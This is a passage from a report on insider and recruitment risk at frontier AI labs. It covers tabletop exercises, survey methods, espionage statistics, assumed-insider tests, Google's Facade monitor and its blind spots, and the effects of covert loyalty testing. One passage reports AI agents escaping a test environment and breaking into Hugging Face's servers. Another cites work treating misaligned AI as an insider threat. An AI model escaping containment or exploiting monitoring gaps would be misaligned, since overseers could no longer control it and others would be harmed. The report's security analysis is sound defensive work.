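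The lab could thank people who report at once and privately warn those who report late. This would partly answer the objection that people will delay reporting if they face no penalty for it. A private warning is unpleasant but far less frightening than dismissal.

Late reports would also let the lab measure the time between the first contact and the report, which an ordinary count leaves out. If the usual delay falls from several months to a few days, staff are probably recognising approaches sooner or becoming more willing to mention them. The average delay will probably rise at first, because some of the first people to use an amnesty will have kept quiet for years.

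## Evidence from surveys, tabletop exercises and tests that assume a disloyal insider

Staged recruitment attempts deceive employees, and records of real attempts depend on employees reporting them. A lab can avoid both problems by rehearsing its response to an attempt, surveying its staff or studying people who became spies. It can also assume that a recruiter has succeeded and measure what the recruited employee could take.

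### Rehearsing a threat to a researcher's parents

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an incident meet, hear an invented story in instalments and say what they would do at each point. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offers organisations packages for running one, with an invitation, slides, a feedback form and a template for the follow-up report. The sample timetable in CISA's *Government Facilities Tabletop Exercise Situation Manual* (2020) takes a morning: a half-hour briefing, 75 minutes on the threat, 90 minutes on the incident and its aftermath, and a half-hour closing discussion called a "hot wash".

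One CISA package, the *COVID-19 Insider Threat Active Shooter Tabletop Exercise* (2023), deals with an armed insider. A lab worried about recruitment would have to write its own scenario, which might go like this.

| Time | The facilitator announces | The players decide |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A researcher tells her manager that two officials have visited her parents abroad and asked about her work. She begs him to keep it to himself. | Whether he may, whom he tells, and what he says to her that evening |
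| 9:45 | Her father's passport renewal has stalled. An official suggests that she meet "a friend" in San Francisco. | Whether she replies, who pays for her own lawyer, and whether she wants the FBI involved |
| 10:30 | She can run code on the model weights, and her team has a release in three weeks. | How to limit what she could copy without revealing that she has reported the visit |
| 11:15 | A colleague asks why the team's permissions have changed. | What he hears, and from whom |

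The players should include her manager's real counterpart, the security and personnel departments, a lawyer and whoever controls access to the weights. The country should be fictional, so that nobody thinks of a particular colleague.

An exercise like this can expose practical gaps in a few hours. The manager may not know whom to call at night. A rule may require the personnel department to record the conversation in a file that dozens of people can open. The company's lawyer may explain that he represents the company and cannot advise the researcher. An evaluator can also count how many people have learned her secret by noon. If fourteen people know, the lab's plan has failed, even if each had a good reason to know.

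The exercise cannot show whether a real researcher would tell her manager, because the scenario begins with her doing so. The players also have no real reason to fear for anyone's parents, and with senior colleagues in the room they will probably be more considerate than they would be three weeks before a release.

A harder version of the exercise leaves out the report. The facilitator mentions only that the researcher has become withdrawn, has cancelled a holiday and is working odd hours, and the players decide whether to do anything. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking information, people had noticed worrying or changed behaviour before the arrest. That is a reason to teach managers to ask staff how they are, but it doesn't show that withdrawal is a useful sign of espionage, because the figure leaves out loyal employees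 who became withdrawn because of a divorce or an illness.

### Asking staff to judge invented situations

A vignette survey describes short situations and asks people how they would judge them or what they would do. It can reach a whole workforce. Employees may also be franker about an invented colleague's conduct than about their own, which is why researchers have used the method to study police corruption.

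Real cases make good vignettes. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes how James Fondren, a retired US Air Force officer, became a source for China. Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman he knew from his country club in Louisiana, suggested that he write opinion papers for a friend, who was supposedly an academic in Hong Kong but actually worked for the Chinese government. Fondren wrote 30 papers between 1997 and 2008, for payments of $800 to $1,500, and visited China as Kuo's guest. In 2001 he took a job at the Pentagon's Pacific Command and regained his top-secret clearance. Some of his later papers contained classified information.

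A lab could turn this into three vignettes about an invented engineer. In the first, he accepts $1,000 from a friend's contact for writing a paper on public developments in AI. In the second, the contact pays for a trip abroad. In the third, he includes an unpublished result in a paper for the contact. Staff would say how serious each act is, whether they would report it and whether they think their colleagues would. If 90% would report the third act but only 20% the first, most staff would not report the contact until the recruiter had already succeeded, and the lab could cover the first act in its next briefing.

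The lab could also vary a detail at random. If half the staff read that the contact is called Wei and half that he is called William, and the first group is much more willing to report him, the lab's briefings may be teaching staff to suspect people because of their names instead of their conduct.

Survey answers measure what people know and approve of, which differs from what they do. Prümmer and colleagues found such a gap for phishing training, and it could easily be wider for recruitment. An employee filling in a form is not being offered money, and may not yet have the debt or grudge that would make an offer tempting. An employee whom a foreign service has already recruited will give the approved answers.

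Security companies sometimes publish polls in which a share of office workers say they would sell a password. These polls deserve particular caution. No one is offering to buy the password, so some respondents may say yes as a joke or to complain about pay, while others may be too ashamed to admit they would sell. The sponsor also usually sells protection against the problem it is measuring. The resulting figure could be too high or too low, and it is weak evidence about engineers with access to model weights.

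### Protecting the people who answer

Surveys are more useful when they ask about past events. A lab could ask employees whether, in the past two years, someone outside the company pressed them for confidential information and they did not report it. A survey can also ask about threats, which harmless test emails cannot cover. But employees who answer "yes" would be admitting that they did not report the approach, so they may not answer truthfully.

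The randomised response method gives people cover by mixing chance into their answers. Each employee privately rolls a die. On a one she answers "yes" and on a six "no", whatever the truth. On any other number she answers honestly. Nobody else sees the die, so nobody can tell what her answer means. The share of "yes" answers should then be:

*share answering yes = 1/6 + (4/6 × true share)*

Suppose 90 of 400 employees (22.5%) answer "yes". Subtracting the sixth who had to say yes leaves 5.8%, and dividing that by four sixths gives a true share of about 8.8%, or 35 people. The lab would learn that roughly 35 employees had kept an approach to themselves, but not who they were.

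About 61 of the 90 who said "yes" had nothing to report and answered that way because of their die roll. This only partly protects employees who were approached, since a "yes" still raises the chance that a given employee is hiding an approach from about 9% to 32%. The lab should therefore still collect the answers without names.

The randomness added by the die also makes the estimate less precise. With 400 answers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 15%. If everyone had answered a direct question honestly, the range would have been about 6% to 12%, and the die method would need roughly five times as many people to be as precise. If only 100 employees answered using the die, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way, which is larger than the estimate.

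In a list experiment, half the staff see four harmless statements, such as "I have worked from an airport this year", and say only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus the sensitive one. If the averages are 1.90 and 1.99, about 9% of the second group admitted to the sensitive statement. Staff don't have to trust a die, but the method is even less precise. With 200 people in each half, and answers that typically differ from the average by about one, the margin of error would be around 20 percentage points.

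Both methods reduce the risk of answering truthfully without removing the fear. An employee whose parents are under threat may distrust any statistical trick and say "no" even when the die roll calls for a "yes". The estimate would then be too low and would leave out the people the lab most needs to find.

### What studies of known spies can show

Herbig's study comes from PERSEREC, a Pentagon research centre founded after John Walker of the US Navy sold secrets for about 20 years. The study covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015, grouped by when they began. Researchers used published accounts of each case to assign the person a main motive. "Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause before the United States.

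| Main motive | Began 1947–79 (68 people) | Began 1980–89 (74) | Began 1990–2015 (67) | All 209 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 (49%) |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 (25%) |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 (13%) |
| Ingratiation, or pleasing someone | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 (9%) |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 (2%) |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 (2%) |

Many offenders had more than one motive. Money was a main or lesser motive for 37 of the 67 most recent offenders, or 55%. The study's own summary gives 28% because it counts money as a share of all the motives recorded. Coercion played some part in 11 of the 209 cases.

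Herbig offers two explanations for the decline of coercion. Until 1989, communist governments could threaten relatives trapped in Eastern Europe, and until attitudes toward homosexuality changed, a foreign service could blackmail people by threatening to reveal that they were gay. Both forms of pressure had largely disappeared by the 1990s.

The study does not give a frontier lab enough reason to ignore coercion, because it covers only American citizens. It leaves out Kuo's courier and lover, Yu Xin Kang, because she was a Chinese national, and it would have left out Linwei Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan for similar reasons. Labs employ many people whose relatives live under governments that still control who may leave. RAND cites a 2024 newspaper report that Russia was forcing Ukrainians to spy by threatening to kill their families.

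The study also counts only spies who were caught and whose cases became public, and coerced spies may be harder to catch. Someone who sells secrets might spend the money or brag about it. Suppose 50 people spy for money and 50 under threat, and investigators catch half of the first group but only a tenth of the second. The public record would then include 25 people who spied for money and five who were coerced, so coercion would seem to account for a sixth of spying rather than half.

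Despite those limits, the study is useful for judging the tests a lab might run. About 60% of the spies in the most recent group volunteered. Of the 40% who were recruited, about 60% were approached by a foreign intelligence service and the rest by family or friends. A tester who poses as a foreign recruiter therefore imitates how only about a quarter of these spies began. Screening by birthplace would also have worked poorly, because 13 of the 30 people in the group whose motives included divided loyalties were born in the United States.

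The study has no comparison group of people with debts or foreign relatives who held similar jobs and stayed loyal, so none of these figures can be used to calculate what share of such people become spies.

### Giving a tester an employee's access

An assumed-insider test works like the "leg-up" in banking tests, except that the tester has an employee's access from the start.

The lab picks a role, such as a researcher six months into the job, and gives an outside tester the account, laptop and badge that such a person would have. A dummy file with the same protections stands in for the model weights. Over several weeks, with the knowledge of a few managers, the tester tries to find the file and get it out. The lab records what the tester reached, how much he could have removed, how long it took anyone to notice and how they responded. It should repeat the test for other roles, because an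 executive's assistant or a contractor may have access that nobody intended.

RAND advises labs to hire an elite outside team, pay it well and give it employee credentials so that it can test for insider threats. The team should also see the system's design and code, and get any further access that would let it test a different part. For labs that expect attacks by states, RAND also recommends an exercise in which a team starts inside the secure environment where the weights are stored and looks for ways to get information out.

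Labs that run tests assuming a disloyal insider still don't tell some people about them, usually the security staff whose alertness they want to measure. The tester should use an account created for a fictional employee. If the account belongs to a real employee, investigators may spend a week suspecting that person.

A test that uses a hired tester can overstate or understate what a recruited employee could do. The tester is probably better at attacking computers and has no fear of prison, but he lacks an employee's years of knowledge about where things are kept and has no colleagues who owe him favours.

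### How Google tested Facade

*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a more realistic exercise, in which Google used its own staff to test whether its monitoring system of that name could find disloyal insiders.

Facade looks for access that doesn't fit the person. It represents each employee mainly by the people she works with, such as those she meets, those who review her code and those who share her manager. It represents each file by who has opened it before. Google had too few real attacks to learn from, so it trained the system to tell genuine pairs of employee and file from pairs it had shuffled at random. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a system trained this way ranks events by a quantity called lift:

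*lift = chance that this kind of employee opens the file ÷ chance that anyone does*

Suppose a chip design accounts for one in 10,000 file openings across the company, but one in 100 among chip engineers. An engineer who opens it has a lift of 100, which is unremarkable. If the design accounts for one in a million openings among advertising staff, an advertising manager who opens it has a lift of 0.01, and the system flags the event. Rarity alone isn't enough to flag an event, since specialists open obscure files every day.

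For the test, 15 full-time employees with an interest in cybersecurity, most of them software engineers, volunteered to play insiders for two weeks under supervision. They chose one of four targets outside their normal work, one of which was AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. They used their own accounts, could work together, and were forbidden to remove any data. Investigators then used the volunteers' reports to identify 980 events in the logs that came from their activity, 325 of which concerned AI research. Google's staff generate about ten billion events a year, even after the company removes repetition.

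Facade ranked employees by how suspicious their past week looked. If analysts had investigated the top ten people each day, they would have reached three or four of the 15 volunteers. This assumes that an analyst recognises an attacker as soon as she investigates one. The analysts would have carried out 100 to 140 investigations over the two weeks, nearly all of innocent people, though ten a day is few for a company with more than 100,000 employees.

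Eleven or twelve of the 15 volunteers would have gone undetected. With so few people in the test, the true detection rate could plausibly be below 10% or close to half. Google has other defences that the exercise didn't count, and the researchers chose to miss some attackers rather than give analysts too many false alarms.

The choice of targets matters more for a lab. Google told the volunteers to look for information outside their own area, which is the behaviour Facade is built to detect. Kantchelian and colleagues state that it cannot detect a rogue employee who takes sensitive files directly related to her work. A foreign service that wants a lab's training methods would have good reason to recruit someone who already works on them. Facade was therefore unlikely to catch Ding if he took files from his own area.

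The system also doesn't cover AI agents, which have no meetings or managers. A recruited engineer might use an agent with broad permissions to collect files. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) calls for governments to test and monitor AI models with sensitive access as potential insiders.

Google excludes private meetings, personal accounts and general browsing from the data Facade analyses. The system's developers also check that certain categories of employees are not over-represented among those it flags.

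### Limiting what one person can take

When a test shows that one employee could steal the weights, the remedy is to reduce access. RAND suggests letting some researchers run any code on the weights but capping how much data each can take off the machine, for example at one gigabyte a month. At that rate, a researcher would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to steal a model with one terabyte of weights. RAND would limit this kind of access to 100 people, who would need ten months if they all worked together.

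A thief may not need the full weights, however. Weights can be compressed with little loss, and part of a model may be useful on its own, so RAND advises labs to assume that the valuable part is at least ten times smaller. One researcher would then need about eight years to steal it, and all 100 working together would need about a month.

RAND proposes letting no more than 50 people work freely with the weights, on an isolated network in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. No more than 20 people could make copies. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND concedes that much existing research software, including popular tools for studying how models work, needs full access to the weights and would break its rules.

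### Whether damage is the better thing to measure

*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that, after the recorder was found at OpenAI, researchers argued that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. There is a good case for prioritizing access controls over loyalty tests. A lab can fix a weakness in its controls and repeat an assumed-insider test to see whether the fix worked, but it can't do the same with an engineer's character. The same fix helps whether the insider acts for money, out of conviction or under threat, and it also hinders an outsider who has stolen an employee's password. This approach also doesn't require the lab to suspect employees because of where their parents live.

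The lab can also benefit from limiting access without knowing how likely recruitment is. If each person with access has the same chance of being recruited, cutting the number of people with access from 200 to 20 reduces the expected number of recruits by 90%, whether that chance is one in 100 or one in 10,000.

But that calculation assumes each person's chance of being recruited stays the same. A foreign service that had spread its efforts over 200 people could concentrate on the remaining 20, learn more about each and press harder. In the worst case, the expected number of recruits would hardly change. The smaller group would be easier to brief, support and protect, but the lab would still have to do those things.

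Not knowing how likely staff are to be recruited or coerced also makes it hard to set a budget. A test that assumes a disloyal insider may show that a recruited administrator could copy the weights in a weekend, but it doesn't help a lab decide whether to spend its next million dollars on preventing that, on lawyers for threatened employees or on keeping out hackers.

RAND recommends that labs facing state attackers supplement access controls with occasional integrity testing of employees. It admits that it is unclear how well these tests predict behaviour, but justifies them on the grounds that some forms have deterred misconduct.

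## Effects of covert loyalty testing on trust, retention and whistleblowing

RAND argues for integrity tests on the grounds that they may deter misconduct. But they could backfire if staff who resent them stop reporting strange contacts, leave for a competitor or feel less obliged to protect the company. No published study appears to have measured how loyalty tests affect AI lab staff. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary workplace monitoring, government laboratories and disputes at OpenAI that involved no known fake attempt to recruit or coerce staff.

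A modest loss of trust could cancel out much of the deterrence from covert testing. Suppose recruiters approach 100 employees over several years. Fifty report it, which ends the attempt, and 4% of the other 50 eventually help, so the lab has two disloyal insiders. If testing cuts the share who help from 4% to 3%, but also makes staff trust the security team less so that only 30 report, then 3% of the remaining 70 is 2.1 people, so the lab is no safer than before.

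### What monitoring does to employees

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 independent samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* and found that monitoring was associated with slightly lower job satisfaction (a correlation of −0.10) and slightly higher stress (0.11). If a company monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54% of the monitored staff were above the company's median stress level, compared with 46% of the others.

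The analysis doesn't support employers' usual justifications for monitoring, which are that it improves performance or prevents misconduct. Monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with performance and 0.09 with counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting the company's resources or mistreating colleagues, so monitored staff behaved very slightly worse. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) reports the same figures for stress and performance.

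Employers may monitor workplaces that already have more misconduct, so a correlation between the two can't establish that monitoring causes it. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) tried to test whether it does in *Stripped of agency*. Their article for managers, republished by EQ Consultants as *monitoring employees makes them more likely to break rules* (2022), describes a survey of more than 100 American employees. Monitored employees were more likely to ignore instructions, damage property and steal office equipment. The researchers then gave another 200 employees a series of tasks and a chance to cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more, though the article does not give the size of the difference.

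Thiel and colleagues' explanation is that people under surveillance feel less responsible for their own conduct. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the person overseeing the surveillance was responsible for how they behaved. A lab would have reason to worry if an engineer came to see protecting the model weights as the security team's responsibility.

Studies of theft, which is closer to what a lab fears, are less discouraging. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and checked the quality of some students' work. Checking made those students less punctual, apparently in retaliation for being distrusted, but had no effect on theft. About 10% of all students stole coins. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by waiters, and found that theft fell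 by about 22%. The software continuously monitored waiters for a particular offence they could easily avoid, and a waiter who was caught could expect to lose the job. A lab's simulated approaches would not be continuous, since most staff would meet one rarely or never.

People who feel watched may also hide things that aren't wrong. In a study of a Chinese factory, Bernstein found that workers under observation concealed what they were doing, though this had drawbacks, and that giving groups of them a little more privacy improved their performance. Lab researchers who expected every new contact to be a tester might stop mentioning job interviews, old classmates or conference friendships, which are the contacts a security team would most like to hear about.

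All these studies concern open monitoring of routine work, and many of the participants worked in call centres or took part in brief experiments. A covert test can affect only the people who learn of it, but most staff would soon find out, because labs face legal pressure to give notice and people who have been fooled tend to tell others.

### Polygraphs at the nuclear weapons laboratories

The closest precedent for loyalty tests on elite researchers began in 1999, when US officials feared that China had obtained the design of an American nuclear warhead. They suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at Los Alamos, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage. After nine months in solitary confinement, Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information, and the judge apologised for the government's treatment of him.

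The Energy Department, which owns the weapons laboratories, ordered polygraph tests for staff in sensitive posts. Congress later widened the programme to cover as many as 20,000 people. At public hearings in September 1999, scientists from Livermore, Sandia and Los Alamos objected that the tests would cast suspicion on loyal colleagues, pry into their health and deter the young researchers the laboratories needed. Alan Zelicoff, a physician at Sandia, later argued in print that the polygraph was a ruse that made the country less secure.

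In 2000 two computer drives holding nuclear weapons data went missing at Los Alamos and turned up behind a photocopier. FBI agents questioned the scientists who had access to the drives and polygraphed some of them. Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, two former members of Congress, reviewed the affair at the energy secretary's request and reported in September that it had devastated morale and productivity. Their finding covered the whole affair, including the criminal investigation and the hostile publicity, so the polygraphs account for only part of the harm.

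The department scaled back polygraph screening in stages. In 2002 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, judged the screening too inaccurate to rely on. The following year the deputy energy secretary told the Senate that he would cut the number of posts that required it to about 4,500. A 2006 rule ended general screening of applicants and employees without a specific cause but kept some random testing.

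No published figure isolates how many scientists left because of the polygraph, and protests at a hearing don't show that any did. The effect on recruitment is a little clearer. Asian-American academic groups called for a boycott of jobs at the weapons laboratories after Lee's arrest, and the New York Times reported in July 2000 that Asian-American scientists were avoiding the laboratories. They were reacting more to Lee's treatment than to the polygraph.

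### Scientists of Chinese descent after 2018

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that came to target many university researchers accused of hiding links with Chinese institutions. Several of these cases failed. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2022, and the department ended the initiative the next month.

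Its effects reached far beyond the people charged. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Had thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Had received federal grants and now avoided applying for them | 45% of past recipients |
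| Felt afraid to conduct research | 42% |

These shares may be too high because frightened scientists had more reason to answer. An earlier survey by Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li of the University of Arizona included a comparison group. About 51% of scientists of Chinese descent reported considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with 12% of other scientists.

Xie and colleagues also traced departures through the addresses scientists list on their publications. About 900 scientists of Chinese descent moved from American institutions to foreign ones in 2010, and 2,621 did in 2021. Departures rose faster after 2018, but the pandemic, visa problems and generous offers from Chinese universities came in the same years, so the initiative does not account for all of the increase.

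Simulated approaches would be much milder than a federal prosecution, but the same people would feel targeted. Even if a lab selected staff for tests entirely by access, its Chinese-born engineers might assume that it had singled them out, because the government had done so before. An engineer who left for that reason could take her knowledge to Beijing, which the test was supposed to prevent.

### Testers who pose as journalists, regulators or researchers

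A foreign intelligence officer may pose as a reporter, an academic or an analyst, so a tester aiming for realism would want to do the same. Employees who have met one fake reporter have reason to distrust the next reporter, who may be real. They have similar reason to distrust regulators and outside safety researchers, whose work depends on lab staff answering their questions.

Some evidence for this effect comes from far outside the AI industry. In 2011 Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann found that vaccination rates then fell by 23% to 39% in districts with more support for Islamist groups. Taliban propaganda drove part of the fall, and AI labs have no equivalent, but parents did turn away real health workers because of fake ones. The FBI has had a similar problem with the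 press. In 2014 it emerged that an agent had impersonated an Associated Press journalist to trace a teenager who was making bomb threats. The AP protested, and the FBI now requires high-level approval before agents pose as journalists.

A lab that uses a fake outsider to test its staff may also break whistleblower law. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected lab employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The Act covers them when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could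 kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

The second ground can cover reports of weak security. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights and to follow what they publish. It therefore probably protects a safety researcher who tells the attorney general that her lab ignores its own rules on weights. SB 53 would not protect a receptionist who reported the same thing, but section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected breach of the law.

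That older section also bars an employer from retaliating against someone because it believes she *may* disclose information. If a researcher offers evidence of a safety violation to a tester posing as a state investigator, dismissing her could therefore be unlawful even though nothing has reached the government.

| Tester's disguise | Is it protected to tell a real one? | Problem with the disguise |
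|---|---|---|
| Federal official | Often | Posing as one and acting the part is a federal crime |
| State investigator | Often | Punishing an employee who discloses could be retaliation |
| Lawyer | Yes, if the employee reveals a trade secret in confidence solely to report a suspected crime or other violation | Staff may stop seeking advice |
| Journalist | Rarely, except about pay and working conditions | Staff may distrust the press |
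| Outside safety researcher | Not under SB 53, though the company may have authorised it | Staff may stop cooperating with auditors |
| Headhunter or consultant | Rarely | None of the above |

How the lab scores the test matters as much as the tester's disguise. A lab that passed only employees who refused to speak to any outsider would teach staff a rule that SB 53 forbids it to adopt. The Act also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel for whistleblower reports, and employees would likely stop using it if they discovered that a message there had come from a tester.

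The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would offer broader protection. It would cover reports of security lapses that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal advanced AI technology. Employees who warned about exposure to espionage would not have to connect it to a catastrophe or a broken safety plan to be protected.

### Leak investigations and security warnings at OpenAI

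One of OpenAI's two public disputes over staff it dismissed after leak investigations involved Leopold Aschenbrenner. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and stole details of the company's technology. Aschenbrenner then sent the board a memo warning that OpenAI was doing far too little to stop foreign states from stealing its secrets, according to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the labs' hunt for insiders. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 for leaking information. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for comment, and that the company had told him the memo was a major reason for dismissing him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his departure.

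The second dispute began on 1 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three safety staff. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of an incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

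*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak's and Wang's accounts. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. He said the company told him in person, but not in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT department never acted on her request to remove it.

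Huxiu, relaying foreign press reports, adds that the security team searched the three researchers' personal phones and found self-deleting messages to and from an outside safety researcher on the messaging app Signal. The dismissals came before the arrest of Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. OpenAI announced the dismissals on 1 October, and the Justice Department announced the arrest on 13 October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reversed this order and said the researchers were suspected of leaking model designs.

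All three deny leaking. In a letter of 8 October they wrote that the company's messages about the dismissals were making colleagues "afraid to speak", and that OpenAI might use the affair to restrict METR's access. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it punished a real breach or a legitimate conversation.

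The staff who remain cannot tell either. Wang concluded that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". She has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but her colleagues could easily share it. If OpenAI now sent a fake outside researcher to its safety team, even for training, many on the team would probably think it was a trap.

Other employees had complained that security was too lax. In November 2026, Reuters cited five people familiar with the matter who said that staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and that some had concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). The company kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone who could read the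 code could see the details of many sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The amount of code may once have slowed a thief down, but an AI agent can now search it.

OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in security, the repository contains no model weights, and it keeps much of its most sensitive work separate under strict controls. According to one source, in August it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report, describes two other employees who warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in. Executives told them testing had to go ahead quickly so the models could come out on time.

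Most of these complaints come from unnamed people, and some sources had left the company. Even so, a lab with unanswered warnings like these can learn about its exposure more easily by investigating them than by staging a fake recruitment attempt. Employees who have watched management ignore a real weakness may also resent a test of their own commitment to security.

### When staff accept being tested

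Employees do not object to every test. In 1991, Mary Konovsky and Russell Cropanzano surveyed 195 employees of a pathology laboratory about its drug tests. Those who thought the procedure was fair trusted management more and were more committed to their jobs, and their view of the procedure mattered more than their view of the outcomes. Drug tests resemble random loyalty tests in that most people who take them have done nothing wrong.

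The monitoring studies support the same conclusion. Ravid and colleagues found that staff viewed monitoring more favourably when it was open and less invasive, although even then it raised stress. In Thiel and colleagues' experiment, monitored people were less likely to cheat if the person in charge treated them respectfully and paid them what they had been promised. The article for managers cites a survey in which just explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised acceptance by about 70%. Thiel told a Wyoming newspaper that most employees in his research reacted badly, particularly to punitive monitoring, though some may see it as a fair way to catch "bad apples" (Cowboy State Daily's *Monitoring Workers A Growing Trend, But Wyoming Researcher Finds It Often Backfires* (2022)).

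An announced programme that reports only totals and punishes nobody would therefore probably do little damage, if its testers never pose as journalists, regulators, lawyers or auditors. The lab could check this by starting with a random half of its teams and comparing how often staff in each half report real contacts, use the internal complaints channel and resign. Few labs have enough people with access to the weights for this comparison to detect a small effect, but it would detect a collapse in reporting.

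Colleagues also have an interest in catching a spy. Alfozan allegedly used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers, and an insider could also give a foreign service his teammates' home addresses or relatives' names. While a spy goes undetected, suspicion can also fall on innocent people. Brian Kelley lost years of his career because the FBI had not yet found Robert Hanssen, and an engineer born in Shanghai has more to fear from an unsolved leak than most of her colleagues do. These are good reasons to detect spies, but they support decoys and access controls at least as well as staged approaches, because staged approaches mostly deceive the colleagues whom detection is meant to protect.

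## Whether recruitment risk can be measured, and what labs claim about it

Even if every engineer who can copy a lab's model weights refused a simulated recruitment approach, its security chief would not have enough evidence to tell the board that recruiters pose little danger. One recruited engineer may be enough to lose the weights, and tests of a few hundred people reveal little about something that rare.

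### The arithmetic of a single failure

Suppose that *n* people can copy the weights, that a foreign service approaches all of them, and that each would yield with chance *p*. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one yields is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each of 200 engineers independently had a 0.5% chance (*p*) of agreeing to hand over the lab's weights, the lab would have a 63% chance of losing them.

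The lab has to estimate *p*, the chance that a given person yields when approached, from tests. If all 200 people pass one test each, *p* could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that value, 200 passes in a row would happen about one time in 20, which is the usual cut-off for ruling a value out. A perfect score therefore can't rule out a 95% chance that at least one of the 200 would yield the next time they were all approached.

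More tests lower the limit slowly.

| Tests passed without a failure | Highest plausible *p* | Chance that at least one of 200 yields, at that *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 45% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 26% |
| 5,700 | 0.05% | 10% |

To show that the chance is below 10%, the lab would need about 5,700 tests without a failure. If it tested all 200 people twice a year, that would take more than 14 years.

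These figures are right only if staff are as likely to yield to the tester as to a real recruiter. If only half of those who would yield to a real recruiter would yield to the tester, the highest plausible *p* after 200 passes doubles to about 3%, and the lab needs about 11,400 tests instead of 5,700. Nobody knows what the fraction is when the test is a message offering $1,500 and the real approach might be a year of friendship followed by an offer of millions.

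The figures also assume that everyone is equally likely to yield. Suppose instead that 190 of the 200 each have a 0.1% chance of yielding, and the other ten, who have debts or grudges, each have an 8.1% chance. The average is still 0.5%. A recruiter who approached ten people at random would have about a 5% chance of recruiting at least one, but a recruiter who approached the vulnerable ten would have a 57% chance. Intelligence officers spend months assessing people to find the vulnerable ones.

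Engineers' risks of being recruited are probably not independent either. A round of dismissals or a fall in the share price could make many of them more receptive at once, and a recruited engineer might bring in a friend.

The result changes if susceptibility is a fixed trait that a person either has or lacks, and a test always reveals which. If all 200 people passed one round, that would prove that none of them would yield, and testing them again would add nothing. The lab would still know little about new staff. If 40 of the 200 left and the lab replaced them from the same pool of applicants, the chance that at least one newcomer was susceptible could be as high as 45%.

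Real people probably fall between these two models. In the university phishing records, some staff were consistently more likely to click than others, but most people who failed one test passed the next. Agreeing to be recruited is a more serious decision than clicking a link, so a person's response to a recruitment attempt may be more stable, but no one has the data to check.

### Base rates and the polygraph

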